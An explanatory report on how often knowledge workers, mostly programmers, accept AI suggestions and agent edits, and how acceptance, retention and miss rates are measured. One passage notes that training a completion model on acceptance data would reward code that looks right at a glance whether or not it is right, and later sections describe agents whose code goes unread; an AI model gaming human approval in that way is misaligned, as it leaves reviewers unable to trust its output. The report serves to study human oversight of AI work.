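# How often knowledge workers accept AI suggestions, and how many errors they miss

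## What does an acceptance rate measure?

In offices, hospitals and law firms, generative AI mostly produces suggestions, such as the next line of a program, a draft reply to a patient, a paragraph of a legal brief or an answer to a business question. A person then accepts, edits or rejects each one. Software companies and employers like to know how often people accept suggestions, but anyone who depends on the finished work has more reason to ask how many suggestions were wrong and how many of the wrong ones people missed.

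The people who make these choices are mostly knowledge workers. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, define knowledge work as nonroutine, mentally demanding activity that centres on creating, applying or combining specialised expertise. Programmers, consultants, lawyers and doctors clearly fit this definition. Customer-service agents fit it less well because much of their work is routine, but they also have to decide whether to accept the replies that software suggests, and they are responsible for what they send.

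### The measures

The best-known measure comes from programming. A code completion is a short piece of code that the editor offers as the programmer types, and that the programmer can accept with one key. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) studied GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant from the code-hosting company GitHub, and defined its acceptance rate as the fraction of displayed completions that the programmer accepts. Acceptance rates for completions are typically about 30%. The other measures differ in what they count and what they divide by.

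| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate by suggestion | suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown |
| Acceptance rate by line | lines accepted ÷ lines shown |
| Acceptance rate by character | characters accepted ÷ characters shown |
| Retention | accepted AI output still present after a stated time, or in the final work ÷ all accepted AI output |
| Adherence | recommendations that the worker's message or action closely matches ÷ recommendations made |
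| Miss rate | wrong suggestions accepted without correction ÷ wrong suggestions shown |

A measure of retention has to specify when to check the accepted text and how much editing to allow. Ziegler and colleagues check each accepted completion after 30 seconds, two minutes, five minutes and ten minutes. They count the completions that are unchanged and, separately, those that are "mostly unchanged", meaning that the single-character edits between the old version and the new one come to less than 33%. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024), on a tool that completes scripts for automating computer systems, uses a "strong acceptance rate", which counts a suggestion as accepted only if the user edits less than half of it. For long written answers, Dell'Acqua and colleagues use retainment, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the answer a consultant submits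 matches the AI's text.

Adherence includes cases where people follow a suggestion without clicking to accept it. A customer-service agent may read the suggested reply and type nearly the same words, which a count of clicks would record as a rejection. When a machine recommends a decision, researchers more often report overrides, which are decisions that depart from the recommendation, than adherence. Studies of risk scores, which are statistical predictions of outcomes such as a defendant's failure to appear in court, usually report overrides.

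The miss rate is much harder to obtain than the rest. Telemetry, the usage data that a software tool records automatically, shows what a worker accepted and when, but someone has to establish separately which suggestions were wrong. One solution is to plant errors. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, built a completion tool for programming students that sometimes offers a deliberately misleading line, such as one that lowers a counter by one where the student needs to raise it. They divide the number of planted lines a student accepts by the number the student sees, which gives a miss rate, though they call it a failed attention-check rate.

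### One tool, several rates

Suppose a programmer sees ten completions in an hour. Eight are single lines and two are six lines each, for a total of 20 lines and 600 characters. She accepts four of the single-line completions, totaling 60 characters, and immediately rewrites most of one. Of the six she doesn't accept, three disappear within half a second because she keeps typing. She writes another 1,140 characters by hand.

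| What the analyst counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions on screen for at least 750 milliseconds | 4 ÷ 7 | 57% |
| All suggestions | 4 ÷ 10 | 40% |
| All suggestions, with the rewritten one as a rejection | 3 ÷ 10 | 30% |
| Lines | 4 ÷ 20 | 20% |
| Characters | 60 ÷ 600 | 10% |
| AI's share of all characters written | 60 ÷ 1,200 | 5% |

Each choice is defensible. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023), an evaluation of Meta's in-house tool CodeCompose, uses the 750-millisecond floor because a developer who had no time to read a suggestion did not really reject it. How to count a rewritten line is a matter of taste. Hutchison and colleagues count a suggestion as rejected if the student edits it straight after accepting it, whereas Ziegler and colleagues count it as accepted and reflect the editing in their retention figures. Counting by line addresses a criticism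 by Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues (2025), in *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo*, that the rate by suggestion gives a single line the same credit as hundreds of lines and gives a partial acceptance full credit.

The last figure, 5%, is a different kind of quantity, which *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) calls the ratio of completed code and treats as the main measure of a completion tool. The ratio's denominator includes the programmer's own typing, so it can rise when she types less, even if she responds to suggestions the same way as before.

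An acceptance rate also depends on how the software counts. GitHub counts a click on Copilot's Copy button as an acceptance but ignores the keyboard shortcut for copying. It also counts every block of code in a chat answer as a separate output. A programmer who asks one question, receives three blocks and copies the one she needs therefore has an acceptance rate of one in three if she uses the button, and zero if she uses the keyboard. The counting rules also change over time. According to GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026), the command-line version of Copilot had always reported zero suggested lines until an update that July, and newer versions no longer count the same edit twice. A firm comparing its spring and autumn figures could therefore see a change even if its programmers worked exactly as before.

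Acceptance becomes harder to define with a coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes and tests a whole change to a program on instruction. Anthropic reports a "suggestion accept rate" for its agent Claude Code, measured per file edit, and its total of accepted lines includes lines that were later deleted. Copilot's agent has no accept step for such edits. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* gives a sample record in which the agent has added 2,342 lines with zero acceptances.

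### Right and wrong suggestions

All of these counts leave out whether the suggestion was any good. Adding that gives four possible outcomes.

| | Worker accepts | Worker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestion is right** | Sound material goes through | Under-reliance, if the worker's own answer is worse |
| **Suggestion is wrong** | A miss; over-reliance, if the worker could have done better alone | The worker avoids the error |

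Some researchers drop the two conditions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, counts any acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance and any rejection of correct advice as under-reliance. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) instead compares the AI with the person. People over-rely when they trust a system that does worse than they would, and under-rely when they turn down one that does better, as when a doctor dismisses an accurate AI diagnosis. This comparison is worth keeping because it separates missing an error from relying too much on the AI. A junior lawyer who accepts an AI's wrong reading of a statute, and would have made the same mistake unaided, has missed an error, but it is hard to say that she relied on the AI too much.

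Testing for over-reliance in this narrower sense requires an experiment in which the person answers, sees the AI's advice, then answers again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme of this sort. It counts a case as over-reliance only when the person was right at first, the advice was wrong and the person switched. One score, relative self-reliance, measures how often people keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong. The other, relative AI-reliance, measures how often people abandon a wrong answer when the advice is correct. In ordinary work, people rarely record a first answer before seeing the AI's. A programmer, for example, sees a completion before she has written the line. Field data can therefore reveal missed errors, if someone checks the output, but seldom over-reliance.

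*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the practice of measuring "advice acceptance" to older experiments on how people take advice from other people. An acceptance rate shows only how often people took the advice. Any study that judges whether they responded appropriately needs separate scores for good and bad advice, because a single rate mixes the two.

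### Two workers with the same rate

Workers with the same acceptance rate can accept different numbers of flawed suggestions. For example, two workers might each accept 300 of the same 1,000 suggestions, of which 600 are sound and 400 flawed. If one accepts only sound suggestions and the other chooses at random, the second will accept, on average, 180 sound suggestions and 120 flawed ones.

| | Careful worker | Random worker |
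|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 300 of 600 | 180 of 600 |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 0 of 400 | 120 of 400 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 30% |
| Miss rate | 0% | 30% |

A manager who sees only the acceptance rate cannot tell these two people apart. The arithmetic behind this is short:

acceptance rate = (share of suggestions that are sound × share of sound ones accepted) + (share that are flawed × miss rate)

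The careful worker's acceptance rate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0, and the random worker's is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3. Both equal 0.30. Even a manager who knows that 400 of the 1,000 suggestions are flawed has one equation with two unknowns, so a 30% acceptance rate is compatible with any miss rate from 0% to 75%, the rate for someone who accepts 300 flawed suggestions and nothing else. A high acceptance rate narrows the range. A worker who accepts 800 suggestions can have accepted at most 600 sound ones, so she accepted at least 200 flawed ones and her miss rate is at least 50%.

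A worker who accepts suggestions at random will, on average, have a miss rate equal to her acceptance rate, whatever share of the suggestions is flawed. A miss rate well below the acceptance rate is a sign that the worker is telling good suggestions from flawed ones.

Two other percentages, the flawed share of accepted suggestions and the retention rate, are easy to confuse with these. Of the 300 suggestions that the random worker accepts, 120 are flawed, so the flawed share is 40%, while her miss rate is 30%. The flawed share depends heavily on the quality of the model. If only 100 of the 1,000 suggestions were flawed and she still accepted 300 at random, her miss rate would stay at 30%, but the flawed share would fall to 10%. If she deletes all 120 flawed suggestions the next day, her retention rate drops to 60% and the errors are gone. Low retention may mean that the tool wasted her time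 or that she checked the suggestions after accepting them.

Psychologists were studying why people miss machines' errors well before generative AI. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, asked whether people are less vigilant in automated settings than in non-automated ones. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) attributes two kinds of mistake to the bias. People make errors of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the aid did not prompt them. Accepting a flawed suggestion can be an error of commission, but an acceptance rate does not record omissions. A lawyer has a miss rate of zero even if she accepts ten genuine cases from an AI system and never looks for an eleventh that would have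 defeated her argument.

### Completions that nobody requested

Acceptance rates are also hard to compare between tools because some suggestions appear without the programmer asking for them. Ziegler and colleagues describe software that first checks whether a completion might be appropriate at that point in the code, then requests one from the model, and then decides whether to display it. The acceptance rate is the share of displayed completions that programmers accept. A company can therefore raise it by showing fewer and safer completions, without changing the model or its users.

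Programmers also reject completions for reasons unrelated to quality. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) gives two plausible explanations for a rejection: the model could not produce a good suggestion for that code, or the programmer did not want one just then. Both can be true at once. A programmer who already knows what to write can ignore a suggestion after a glance. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* tries to separate out some of this noise with a cancel rate, which counts only explicit dismissals, such as pressing the escape key or moving the cursor, and excludes cases in which the programmer keeps typing. A low acceptance rate may show little more than that the tool interrupts often.

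A worker who asks a chat assistant for help has described her problem and waited for the reply, so she will probably use more of it than she would of a completion she didn't request. Acceptance is also harder to define for a chat answer. She might copy one paragraph, or read the whole answer and then write her own. If she rejects the first draft and uses the second, her acceptance rate is 50% counted by draft and 100% counted by task. A firm that found a 70% rate for chat answers and a 30% rate for completions could not conclude from those rates that its chat users were more credulous.

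A high acceptance rate is ambiguous too. GitHub tells its customers that a high rate for completions indicates relevant and useful suggestions, which may well be true. If the number of flawed suggestions in the example fell from 400 to 100 and the careful worker still accepted half of the sound ones, her acceptance rate would rise from 30% to 45% without her being any less careful. But Ziegler and colleagues give the example of a developer whose faulty tab key accepts 80% of suggestions by accident. They also point out that a company could raise the rate by cutting each suggestion in half and showing the two parts one after the other. If programmers used to accept 30 of 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 60 and still reject 70, a rate of 46% for the same code. GitHub later acknowledged, in *The road to better completions*, that a heavy focus on acceptance could favour a high volume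 of short, simple suggestions, and its team now also optimises for characters that programmers accept and keep.

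## How often do programmers accept code completions, and how much do they keep?

Companies that publish figures from everyday use mostly report that programmers accept about three in ten of the completions they see. This rate depends heavily on how the software selects which completions to show, not only on the programmers. Programmers also delete many accepted completions within minutes. Most of the published usage data dates from 2022 to early 2025, so it describes weaker models than programmers use today.

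### From keystroke to log entry

Two accounts of in-house tools set out the steps in some detail. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, studied a large technology company's tool, which has more than 10,000 installations. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, built one for their own research centre in St Petersburg. The two tools differ in places, but a completion goes through roughly these steps:

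1. The programmer types or pauses, and the tool treats this as a request.
2. A filter may check whether this is a good moment, and cancel the request if the programmer seems unlikely to accept anything.
3. The tool sends the code before the cursor to a language model, sometimes with other material that it has looked up.
4. The model writes a suggestion, which the tool may shorten, reformat or discard.
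5. The editor displays the suggestion as grey "ghost text" at the cursor.
6. The programmer presses the tab key to accept it, or carries on typing.
7. The tool logs the outcome. The technology company's log also includes the share of the suggestion that she accepted and any edits she made to it before the next request.

Acceptances are easy to record because the programmer presses a key to accept a suggestion. The acceptance rate depends on whether the tool divides acceptances by requests, generated suggestions or only displayed suggestions.

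Researchers mostly infer rejections. Al Awad and colleagues count a suggestion as rejected if the programmer triggers another one without inserting the first, or if 30 seconds pass without any activity. A programmer who reads a suggestion, spots a bug and types something else therefore leaves the same record as one who never looked at it.

### The published rates

Much of the acceptance rate's standing as a measure comes from a 2022 study by Ziegler and colleagues, which compared GitHub's own data on Copilot usage with survey answers from the same developers. Bakal and colleagues report that acceptance predicted perceived productivity better than the other measures the study tried, so GitHub recommended it to customers and the software company Zoominfo adopted it. But a programmer can feel productive while accepting code that fails a week later, so we can learn little about errors from this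 link.

In GitHub's later studies, programmers accepted close to 30% of Copilot's suggestions. Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards (2023), in *Sea Change in Software Development*, found that 934,533 Copilot users accepted 28.9% of suggestions in the first three months and 32.1% in the next three. Dohmke was GitHub's chief executive at the time. GitHub's 2024 study with the consulting firm Accenture, *Quantifying GitHub Copilot's impact in the enterprise with Accenture*, reported an acceptance rate of about 30%.

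| Programmers | Period | Acceptance rate | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 934,533 Copilot users | Published 2023 | 28.9%, then 32.1% of suggestions | Vendor |
| Accenture's developers | Published 2024 | About 30% of suggestions | Vendor, with a customer |
| More than 400 developers at Zoominfo | November–December 2024 | 33% of suggestions, 20% of lines | Customer (Bakal and colleagues) |
| Research centre in St Petersburg | Published 2025 | 18.4% of suggestions, before filtering | The tool's developers (Al Awad and colleagues) |
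| 113 developers at a technology company | Published 2026 | About 9.5% of suggestions | Academics, using company logs (Jiang and colleagues) |

Zoominfo, which pays for Copilot, found about the same acceptance rate as GitHub, which sells Copilot and has an interest in showing that people use it. Bakal and colleagues, who reported Zoominfo's rate, say it is also in line with Google's. They say they don't know why companies with different tools have such similar rates.

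The agreement may owe something to which companies publish. The two lower rates in the table come from studies whose main subject was how to avoid showing unwanted suggestions. Jiang and colleagues never state an overall rate, but it follows from their accuracy figures. The technology company already had a filter that predicts whether a developer will accept a suggestion. In the final fifth of the logs, this filter correctly classified 15.3% of the accepted suggestions, 61.8% of the rejected ones and 57.4% of all suggestions. If *a* is the acceptance rate, then:

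15.3% × *a* + 61.8% × (1 − *a*) = 57.4%

This gives an *a* of about 9.5%. The large difference from Zoominfo's figure more likely comes from the tools, the work and the counting rules than from these developers checking three times as carefully.

Acceptance rates also vary a lot within one company. At Zoominfo, which recorded about 6,500 suggestions a day over 26 days, the rate ranged from about 14% to 32% depending on the programming language. TypeScript, Java and Python were above 30%, while HTML, CSS, JSON and SQL, which programmers use for web pages, data files and databases, were lower. A team that moved from Python to web pages could therefore see its acceptance rate fall without changing how it reviews suggestions. The rate also usually rose at weekends, and Bakal and colleagues can't explain why.

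Zoominfo's developers seem to favour short completions. They accept 33% of suggestions but only 20% of lines, which would make the average accepted suggestion about 60% as long as the average suggestion shown, and about half as long as the average rejected one. Partial acceptances might account for some of this difference. Developers could be accepting short completions because they can check them at a glance, but it could equally be that short completions more often just finish a line the developer was already typing.

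The rise in GitHub's acceptance rate from 28.9% to 32.1% also has several possible explanations. People may have learned when the tool was worth consulting. Those who disliked it may have used it less, so more of the data came from keener users. Or people may have started to check suggestions less.

### What predicts acceptance

Jiang and colleagues compared accepted and rejected suggestions in about 66,000 log entries from 113 developers on 12 projects over six months. They tested more than 50 features, such as suggestion length and time of day. They counted a feature as important only if the difference was statistically significant and large enough, with a Cliff's delta above 0.147 or below -0.147. Cliff's delta is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted suggestion has a higher value than a randomly chosen rejected one, minus the probability of the reverse.

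Developers who had accepted a larger share of suggestions over the previous seven days were more likely to accept the next one, and the same was true of projects. Accepted suggestions also tended to come from developers whose requests were further apart, from projects with less existing code before the cursor, and from older versions of the editor.

Most features of the individual suggestion did not distinguish accepted suggestions from rejected ones, including its length, its similarity to the code above it, the time of day and whether it was a working day. Jiang and colleagues argue that developers value quality over speed, because developers who accept more suggestions also wait longer for them on average. The evidence is weak, since the wait for a particular suggestion made no meaningful difference to whether it was accepted.

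They then trained a small neural network on 12 of the features to predict each decision. It was right 97.3% of the time on the final fifth of the logs. Developers rejected about 90.5% of those suggestions, so always predicting rejection would have been right equally often. On a fairer test with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, where guessing gets 50%, the network scored 92.2%. Removing the editor version cut accuracy on the full test set by 7.4 percentage points, and removing the developer's recent acceptance ratio cut it by 6.5. Removing any other feature cut it by at most 2.4 points.

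The company explains the link between editor version and acceptance by saying that the editor version corresponds to the version of the AI model. It says that as programming libraries changed, a model trained on older code gave less relevant suggestions, so developers accepted fewer of them. That is plausible, but developers also used the newer versions later, so the same pattern would appear if the novelty of the tool wore off.

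The network's 12 features include neither the suggested code nor any measure of whether it works, yet the network predicts what the developer will do with it. This may be because developers accept or reject suggestions largely out of habit. A more charitable explanation is that their history reflects how well the tool suits their work. Someone who writes routine code in a popular language will get good suggestions every week and keep accepting them, and she may well read each one.

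Decisions at the research centre in St Petersburg were much harder to predict. Al Awad and colleagues' model also relies mainly on recent acceptances, but given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, it scores the accepted one higher only about 73% of the time. Its other inputs concern the programmer's state of mind. People accepted suggestions less often when they were typing fast without pausing, or when they were making heavy use of the editor's help functions and automatic fixes.

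### Raising the rate by showing less

Al Awad and colleagues used their model as a filter. It uses signals such as typing speed, pauses, undo commands and the number of open files to estimate the probability that the programmer would accept a suggestion. The tool calls the language model only if that probability is above 10%. They chose a low threshold because they considered it worse to withhold a useful suggestion than to show an unwanted one. In a test on 464 past suggestions, the filter would have blocked 41.6% of those that programmers rejected and only 3.5% of those they accepted.

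After they switched it on, the acceptance rate nearly doubled.

| | Before the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 2,319 | 2,190 |
| Requests blocked | 0 | 768 |
| Suggestions generated | 2,319 | 1,422 |
| Suggestions accepted | 427 | 486 |
| Accepted ÷ generated | 18.4% | 34.2% |
| Accepted ÷ requests | 18.4% | 22.2% |

Much of this rise is arithmetic, because filtering out suggestions that programmers would reject raises the acceptance rate. If the filter had been running in the first period and had performed as it did in the test, it would have removed roughly 790 rejected suggestions and 15 accepted ones. That would have left about 410 acceptances out of 1,515 suggestions, or 27%. So the filter could have added almost nine percentage points without any change in the programmers' behavior.

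The other seven points need a different explanation, unless the filter worked better in use than in the test. Only nine developers used the tool for a sustained period, and most of them had never used an AI plug-in in their editor, so they may have got better at using it. Al Awad and colleagues compared two periods and did not assign the filter at random, so they can't separate its effect from changes in the people or their tasks.

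A filter like this picks moments when the programmer is receptive, but it cannot screen out wrong code because it runs before any code exists. This makes the miss rate, as well as the acceptance rate, harder to interpret. For example, if 1,000 requests would produce 200 flawed suggestions and a programmer would accept 36 of them, her miss rate would be 18%. Suppose a filter then blocks 35% of the requests, regardless of whether the code would have been flawed, but spares nearly everything she would have accepted. She now sees 130 flawed suggestions and still accepts about 36. Her miss rate rises to 28%, although she is no less careful and about the same number of errors enters the program.

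Both research teams trained their filters to predict whether programmers would accept a suggestion. This kind of training treats a bug that a programmer accepted as a positive example, and sound code that she ignored because she was busy as a negative one. That does limited harm in a filter that only decides when to interrupt people. But if a company trained the completion model itself on the same data, it would reward code that looks right at a glance, whether or not it is right.

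According to ITPro's *UK government programmers trialed AI coding assistants from Microsoft, GitHub, and Google* (2025), GitHub will train AI models on interaction data from users of certain Copilot plans unless they opt out. If that data includes which completions users accepted, Copilot's acceptance rate will partly measure how well the training worked. A company that reported a rise in acceptance from 30% to 40% would then need separate evidence, such as test results, to show that the code had improved.

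### What happens after acceptance

Only 15% of the code that AI assistants generated in a British government trial was used without any edits, according to the government's press release *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*. The Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) ran from November 2024 to February 2025 and made 2,500 licences available across central government, mainly for Copilot and Google's Gemini Code Assist. The Government Digital Service's *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025) reports that the organisers also recorded the acceptance rate, but the 15% figure appears to measure what programmers did with the code afterwards. The government presents this figure as proof that engineers were careful to check and correct the code.

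Martin Reynolds of the software company Harness drew a gloomier conclusion from the same number, telling ITPro that engineers still have to edit 85% of the government's AI-generated code by hand. He is right about the amount of editing if the 15% is a share of accepted code. But if it is a share of everything the assistants generated, the other 85% would include code that engineers never used. If they accepted 20% of the lines, as at Zoominfo, then 15% of the total would be three-quarters of what they accepted, so most of the accepted code would have gone in unedited.

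The press release doesn't include the method used to measure this figure. The organisers used both telemetry and surveys, and a survey answer would be much weaker evidence than telemetry. Markson (2025), in *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, notes that the trial's report includes a caveat that optimism may have led people to overestimate the time they saved. They could just as easily have overestimated how much they edited.

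Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, because they followed the code itself. They used an extension for the VS Code editor that saves the file whenever the developer pauses for a second. For each accepted completion, they looked for the same lines in later versions of the file and recorded what had changed. The resulting dataset, DECODE, has 53,614 before-and-after pairs from 1,141 developers, which trace what happened to 5,831 completions by 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. The median completion was nine lines long. Of the completions, 88% continued existing code, and the rest responded to a comment in ordinary language.

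They measure how much of a completion survives by counting the single-character edits between the original and the last version:

share remaining = 1 − (characters removed + characters replaced) ÷ length of the original completion

Developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes. Most completions were either kept almost whole or removed. In 36% of cases, developers added less than 5% of the final code themselves. When developers edited a completion, their first edit removed it 21% of the time. Some tried to adapt the code before removing it. For example, when the first edit only changed names or values, the next edit removed the completion 23% of the time.

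Liang and colleagues used a language model to sort the edits by purpose, and it agreed with human raters on 94% of a sample.

| Purpose of the edit | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Changing what the code does | 56% |
| Improving quality, such as fixing syntax or adding comments | 14% |
| Customising names and values | 10% |
| Removing the completion | 9% |

This matters for the British figure because developers can edit a completion without correcting a mistake. Adding a feature to a completion that already worked and repairing a mistake in its logic both change what the code does, so they fall into the same category. Developers can also rename a variable to match the rest of the file without judging whether the code is right.

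Of the edits, removals came earliest, after an average of 24 minutes, followed by quality fixes at 28 minutes and customisation at 49. Liang and colleagues infer that developers first decide whether to keep the code, then fix it, then adapt it. If so, some people accept a completion so that they can examine it properly. Nine lines are easier to judge in place, where the editor can colour them and flag errors, than as grey text that vanishes at the next keystroke.

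The 31% probably overstates how often developers abandon completions in general, because Liang and colleagues built the DECODE dataset from files that were likely to contain edits to a completion. DECODE does include completions that survived intact, but a completion that someone accepted and never edited was less likely to be included. If one such completion were missing for every completion in the dataset, the share abandoned within 15 minutes would be about 16%.

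The other reason is a similarity test. To make sure they were still looking at the same piece of code, the researchers dropped later versions that no longer closely resembled the original, unless the code had been deleted entirely. Heavily rewritten completions could therefore fall out of the data while deleted ones stayed in, which would inflate the share of deletions and make the split between keeping and deleting look sharper than it is.

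People seem to edit code more when they have asked for it. Liang and colleagues cite logs from about 1,000 Google developers who requested changes in ordinary language. After accepting the result, they edited the code by hand 62% of the time. Requesting a change is a different task from completing a line, and requests for whole changes now often go to coding agents.

### What a one-third rate implies about checking

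When a programmer accepts a third of her completions, some of her rejections are surely judgements about quality. One Zoominfo developer reported using a suggestion "if it makes sense" and said that suggestions are "wrong a lot of the time". But a programmer could also accept a third without judging them, like the random worker in the earlier example, and the evidence on typing speed suggests that timing accounts for a fair number of rejections.

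Zoominfo's 33% acceptance rate doesn't show how many incorrect suggestions its developers accepted. Bakal and colleagues cite an early evaluation of Copilot in which about 29% of suggestions were correct, about 20% were incorrect and the rest were partly correct. The 29% is close to Zoominfo's 33%, but the similarity means very little because the figures come from different tasks. Even if Zoominfo's developers had seen exactly that mix, they could have accepted all of the incorrect suggestions, which would make up 20 of the 33 accepted out of every 100, or none of them. Their miss rate could therefore have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

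If Zoominfo's developers abandoned completions as often as those in DECODE, they would accept 33 of every 100 suggestions they saw, drop about 10 of those within 15 minutes and keep about 23. Dropping an accepted suggestion is decent evidence that the developer checked it, although she may also delete working code because she has changed her mind about what to build.

The 23 completions that remain are the ones that matter for errors. A completion can survive because the developer tested it and found that it worked, or because she never went back to it. Liang and colleagues could not check which of the surviving completions worked because they had no tests to run on the developers' files.

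## What changes when an AI agent writes the whole change?

A programmer who uses a coding agent has to judge a whole change, which may run to hundreds of lines across several files. *Agentic Much?* (2026) examined a random sample of 790 commits, or saved sets of changes, by Anthropic's agent Claude Code. The median commit added 70 lines, compared with nine lines for the median completion in the DECODE data. A few commits were far larger, and the largest added 1.6 million lines.

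Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with it. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), the first controlled study of how developers work with agents, found that agents reduced the effort of finishing a task, but that it was still a problem to make sure users understand what the agent does.

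A programmer accepts a completion once, by pressing a key, but someone can approve an agent's work at up to five points.

| Point | What the person accepts | What a refusal looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent's outline of what it will do | She asks for a different plan |
| Action | One command or file edit, before the agent carries it out | She denies permission |
| Edited files | The code that the agent has written | She reverts it, rewrites it or asks again |
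| Commit | The version that she saves to the project's history | She leaves lines out |
| Pull request | A proposed change to a shared program | Someone closes it without merging it |

Acceptance rates measured at different points aren't interchangeable, because a programmer can approve every action an agent takes and then discard all of its code. She can also skip review at most of these points by letting the agent act without asking, committing its code unread, and merging her own pull request.

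### METR's trial and what came after

The most detailed evidence on developers checking AI code at length comes from early 2025, when agents were much weaker. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and agent. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

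These developers accepted less than 44% of what Cursor generated. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In screen recordings of 44 tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output.

The 44% comes from Cursor's own records for 13 of the developers. The share who read every line is weaker evidence because the developers reported it themselves, and they badly misjudged how AI had affected their speed. But their reports fit with how they rejected code. A programmer can dismiss a completion at a glance, whereas these developers often reviewed, tested or modified the AI's code before rejecting it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then reverted everything and did the work himself.

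METR has since found signs that AI now saves time, but has struggled to measure how much. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers needed an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them held back some tasks in case they had to do them without it. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, though METR gives reasons to doubt answers of this size.

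These follow-ups concern speed and value, so they don't show whether developers still read every line. The volume of code makes that unlikely. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If a developer who spends 9% of her time checking AI output had eight times as much to check, reading it all at the same pace would take 72% of her time. She would probably read less of it or read it faster, which may be reasonable if the code has improved enough.

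### How much agent-written code do people keep?

Google's Transform Code is halfway between a completion tool and an agent. The developer selects some code and types a short instruction, such as "simplify this". The tool shows its proposed edit beside the original, and the developer accepts or discards it. In *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing*, Nam, Omran and colleagues (2025) studied four weeks of logs from developers who used the tool regularly.

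| Next action in the same part of the code | After accepting | After rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting | 32.9% | 20.1% |
| Typing | 28.7% | 33.5% |
| Asking the tool again | 11.9% | 24.3% |

The first two figures after acceptance add up to the 62% that Liang and colleagues cite for editing by hand. Nam and colleagues counted only actions that took place within ten minutes and in the same part of the code, so an edit that the developer accepted and left alone would apparently not be in the denominator. Typing nearby can also mean that the developer has moved on to the next line. The 62% is therefore not the share of accepted edits that needed repair. Even so, acceptance was often provisional, since developers accepted some edits to work on them.

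For full agents, the best evidence comes from Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, who collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories, the shared stores that hold a project's code. The developers had installed a tool that logs their conversations with agents and links them to the resulting commits. Baumann and colleagues replayed the agent's edits in order, labelled each line that it wrote, and checked which lines were in the commit:

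retention = agent-written lines in the commit ÷ all lines the agent wrote

By this measure, people kept 59.4% of agent-written code. They deleted about 30% before committing, and the agent overwrote most of the rest, typically after the user objected. The deletions were mostly genuine. In 92 of the 100 that were checked, the deleted code did not reappear in the commit in any form.

An earlier release of the data, from April 2026, gave a retention rate of 44.3%, and Liang and colleagues still quote that figure. The dataset more than tripled in size between the two releases and its mix of projects and agents changed, so the rise to 59.4% is not good evidence that agents improved or that users became less demanding. Both figures are probably too high for agent use in general, because a developer who abandons a session's output entirely never commits the log, and the researchers never see it.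 They could also match code to sessions clearly enough for this calculation in only 47.7% of cases.

In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which is known as vibe coding. In 25%, the person wrote all of it and used the agent for other tasks, such as explaining existing code. The rest were mixed. Vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to more than 50% in recent months. However, the users are early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16% of all sessions come from the tool's own repository.

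Retention was higher in vibe coding (65.0%) than in mixed sessions (55.9%). Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean that the agent's code was better or that users looked at it less carefully. They also found that Claude Code users interrupted the agent or objected to its work in about half of all turns, and that users objected about as often in vibe coding as in other sessions. These users were clearly paying attention, but a user can report that a button doesn't work, or send a screenshot of a broken page, without having read any of the code. Such objections catch faults that show on the screen, but are much less likely to catch a security hole.

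### Permission for each action

By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

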